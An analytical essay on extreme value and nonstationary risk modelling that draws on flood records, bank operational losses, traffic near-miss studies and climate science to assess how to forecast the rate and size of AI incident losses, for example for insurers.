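When conditions change, an analyst can also discard old data. Blum et al. (2019) tested this on a measure of drought, the level that a river's lowest seven-day flow of the year exceeds in nine years out of ten. In simulations based on 174 gauges, using only the latest 30 years of data whenever a trend was detectable gave less error and bias than using the whole record.

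*Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* analyzes 84 American river gauges with more than 100 years of data each. The researchers split a record wherever they found a significant shift and fitted each part separately. This improved estimates of moderate floods, though the improvement varied with the region and with how much people had disturbed the river. Very large floods are harder to estimate this way because each part of a split record contains fewer of them.

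*Simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments based on observed annual peak flows* (Hecht, Barth and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods of estimating 10-year and 100-year floods, using artificial records with the statistical properties of real American rivers. One method assumed that floods did not change over time, one allowed only the typical flood to change, and two also allowed the variability to change. The fifth was quantile regression, which does not assume a distribution. Because the researchers had created the records, they knew the true values and could measure each error as a fraction of the true value.

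In some realistic simulated cases, it was worth modeling changes in both the typical flood and the variability of floods. *Data for simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments* (Hecht, Fiala and colleagues, 2022) explains that the estimates apply to the last years of each artificial record. The experiment therefore supports updating a model to current conditions but does not test extrapolation.

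No method was best everywhere. Quantile regression did especially well on data with strong negative skewness (a long lower tail) and especially badly on data with strong positive skewness. Hecht and colleagues also identify positive skewness and increasing variability as difficult for conditioned models in general. AI losses probably have both properties. Even their logarithms have a long upper tail if the losses follow a power law, and larger deployments may widen the gap between ordinary and extreme losses.

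Flood records also suggest conditioning the frequency parameter before the scale parameter. According to *Changes in the Frequency of Flood Events Across the United States* (2025), changes in how often American floods occur are easier to detect than changes in their size. This fits the earlier calculations for AI, in which 30 losses were enough to detect only a very large change in scale.

A forecast that is less accurate on average can still be the better basis for a decision. *How should flood risk assessments be done in a changing climate?* (2014) describes a method by Rosner, Vogel and Kirshen that starts by assuming no trend but also estimates the damage from missing a real one. A town might reasonably build a higher wall on weak evidence of rising floods if the wall is cheap and a flood would be ruinous. Public bodies have been slow to use any of these methods. The Environment Agency's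 *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* found that researchers apply conditioned models widely, but it found few examples of flood authorities using them in decisions.

### Banking tests measure fit

The evidence from banking is weaker. In *Modeling operational risk depending on covariates*, Embrechts, Mizgier and Chen compare a constant extreme value model with one in which the rate and severity of losses vary with covariates, including weaknesses in each company's internal controls. They report that the second model is better in "statistical fit and realism", but this does not show that it forecasts later losses better. In their larger study of media-reported bank losses, Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Hofert also chose between models by how well they described losses already in the database.

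Control weaknesses have an advantage over time or total use as a covariate because they differ between companies in the same year. An analyst can therefore estimate their effect without relying on a trend that many other variables share. But if a large loss leads auditors to look harder and find weak controls, the weaknesses will be correlated with severe losses without having predicted them. A fair test would use only weaknesses that auditors reported before the loss.

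Banks also can't directly test the forecasts that matter most to them. Suppose a bank estimates the annual loss that it will exceed in only one year out of 1,000. If the estimate is right, there is a 98 percent chance of 20 years with no larger loss. If the bank will in fact exceed that amount one year in 100, the chance is still 82 percent. Banks can test their forecasts of smaller losses, but those tests don't check the extrapolation to the largest ones.

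### Estimating crashes from near misses

Road-safety researchers handle the shortage of severe events differently. In *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, Songchitruksa calls crashes a poor basis for analysis because they are rare and random, the data arrive late, and reporting is inconsistent. He proposes applying extreme value theory to more frequent traffic events instead. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* explains that this approach estimates the probability of a crash from how close road users come to one, without using crash records.

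One common measure of closeness is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of zero or less means a crash. An analyst might count every gap under one second as a near miss and treat the amount by which it falls short of one second as the excess *y*. The generalized Pareto distribution then gives the chance that a near miss is a crash:

P(crash | near miss) = P(y ≥ 1) = (1 + ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

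Suppose a junction has 1,000 near misses a year and the scale σ is 0.2 seconds. The estimated number of crashes depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 3.2 |
| −0.10 | 1.0 |
| −0.15 | 0.1 |
| −0.20 | 0 |

At a shape of −0.20, the distribution ends at the point of collision, so the model implies no crashes. If the true shape is −0.10, we can estimate the crash rate from a year of near misses to within a factor of about 3.4 in either direction, allowing for errors in both parameters. Two or three recorded crashes would give about the same precision. Using near misses would therefore save a year or two of waiting for crashes at this junction, assuming that the distribution holds all the way to a collision.

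That assumption is doubtful. In many near misses somebody brakes or swerves, while some crashes happen because neither driver saw the other. If those crashes come from a separate process, estimates based on near misses will undercount them.

Covariates such as traffic volume can help account for changing conditions. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of traffic conflict extremes for crash estimation* (2019) combines them with the peaks-over-threshold method. It compares this method with the block method, which uses only the most extreme near miss in each block of time, and finds the block method preferable when near misses are spread fairly evenly over the blocks. Otherwise the threshold method should do better.

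The choice of threshold is a weak point here too. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling* notes that an arbitrary threshold can bias the estimated crash risk, and lets the threshold vary with current traffic. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) gives some support for a moving threshold. A threshold model with a moving threshold predicted more accurately overall than the corresponding block model when two measures of closeness were used together, but with a single measure, the better method depended on the measure.

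That result favors one way of selecting near misses over another, but it does not show how much adding covariates helps on its own. More flexible models are also appearing. *A Bayesian deep learning-driven framework* criticizes earlier models for using few covariates and fixed relationships, and uses a neural network to set the parameters of the extreme value distribution as conditions change. A neural network can fit chance patterns more easily than those earlier models, so it needs a stricter test on new data.

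Recorded crashes can be a weak test of a forecast. If a junction had three crashes during the test period, any forecast from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes would be consistent with that count, so a constant forecast and one from a conditioned model could easily both pass.

Driverless cars could provide a much better test, because their sensors can measure gaps continuously and their operators must report crashes. The 64 Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study are enough to estimate the fleet's crash rate to within about 28 percent. An analyst could fit models with and without covariates to the fleet's near misses and compare their predictions with that rate, but the near misses and crashes would have to come from the same software version.

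### Why temperature is an accepted covariate

Climate scientists routinely condition extreme value models on global temperature, even though a single weather station often has too few extremes to show that temperature matters. They have independent physical reasons to expect an effect. For example, air can hold about 7 percent more water vapor for each degree Celsius of warming, which allows heavier rain. Researchers can also use climate models to simulate the same period with and without human emissions, so they do not have to infer the whole effect from the extremes they want to explain.

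They can also combine evidence from many places. If *m* stations have fluctuations with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent stations for estimating a common trend. With 100 stations and a correlation of 0.2, this is only about five, because neighboring stations share the same weather. Even so, five independent records reduce the margin of error by more than half.

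An effect with a sound physical basis can still vary from place to place. In the USGS study, most adjusted flood estimates were higher than the constant ones in Minnesota and Iowa but lower in Montana and Wisconsin. Higher temperatures can increase floods on one river by making rain heavier and reduce them on another by shrinking its snowpack.

### Carrying the results over to AI

The constant model did well for floods partly because rivers change slowly. AI incidents may be increasing so quickly that the same model would be badly out of date. We can compare the two situations by calculating the expected squared error of each forecast, using the logarithm of the rate. For *n* incidents spread over five years, with a rate that grows by *g* a year on the log scale, the approximate errors one year ahead are:

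constant model: 9g² + 1/n

updated constant model: g² + 3/n

extrapolated trend: 5.5/n

The terms with *g* come from ignoring growth, and the terms with *n* come from chance. Setting the errors equal gives the annual growth at which each more ambitious forecast begins to do better:

| Incidents in five years | Updated model beats constant model | Extrapolation beats updated model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 42% | Above 206% |
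| 12 | Above 16% | Above 58% |
| 30 | Above 10% | Above 33% |
| 100 | Above 5% | Above 17% |

The first row is very rough because the approximation is poor with two incidents. If severe AI incidents are growing by 55 percent a year, as entries in the AI Incident Database were in 2025, the updated constant model should beat the constant model with as few as 12 incidents. With 30 incidents, extrapolation would do better than either. The general preference for constant models in flood records is therefore weak evidence against conditioned models for AI.

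The forecast horizon also differs. In the river tests, models predicted decades ahead, often as far ahead as the data went back. An AI insurer may need only next year's rate, and a trend has much less time to diverge from the actual rate in one year than in 30.

But these calculations assume that growth continues. If it stops after the fifth year, extrapolation always does worse, because it is biased and the updated constant model is not. If growth is equally likely to continue or stop, the updated model still has the smaller expected error, whatever the growth rate or the number of incidents. Extrapolation is therefore justified only when there is positive evidence that the cause of growth will persist, such as signed contracts that commit customers to using more AI. Companies can change a model's safeguards within days of an incident, so growth is more likely to stop suddenly for AI incidents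 than for floods on most rivers.

The updated model's advantage on physically altered rivers carries over to AI in part, because developers know exactly when they released a model, changed its filters or gave it access to a customer's payment system. An analyst with those dates would not have to guess from incidents alone when a shift occurred. Luke and colleagues' result with the runoff coefficient also suggests looking for change in the process that produces harm, which for AI could mean tracking the permissions that customers give to agents. Unlike incident counts, permissions do not change when press coverage falls.

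However, an altered river may stay in its new condition for decades, while an AI system may last only months. With six losses a year above $1 million and a new model every six months, an analyst would have about three losses per model. The analyst would therefore have to assume that some parameters, most plausibly the shape of the tail, stay the same from one model to the next.

Near misses could supply more data, but AI has no general measure of how close an event came to disaster, like the gap between two cars in road-safety studies. The OECD's hazards and the near harms in the AI Incident Database are mostly described without such a measure. Narrow cases can be more promising. For example, if a payment limit blocks an AI agent's mistaken transfers, the agent's operator can record the amount of each one and estimate how often transfers above $1 million would occur without the limit. The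 estimate would not include failures that disable the limit, which could cause the largest losses.

AI use is a less well-justified covariate than temperature. The amount of use must affect the number of incidents, but no known law determines how quickly incidents rise with use, and the elasticities implied by Trout and colleagues' data vary widely. For capability scores, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

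Pooling many customers could narrow those estimates, as pooling stations does for climate, although customers of one developer share its faults. By the formula above, 1,000 customers whose losses have a correlation of 0.05 give about as much information about a common trend as 20 independent customers. Comparing customers in the same month largely cancels out these shared faults, so insurers with many customers on one model could estimate the effect of use long before they could estimate the overall trend.
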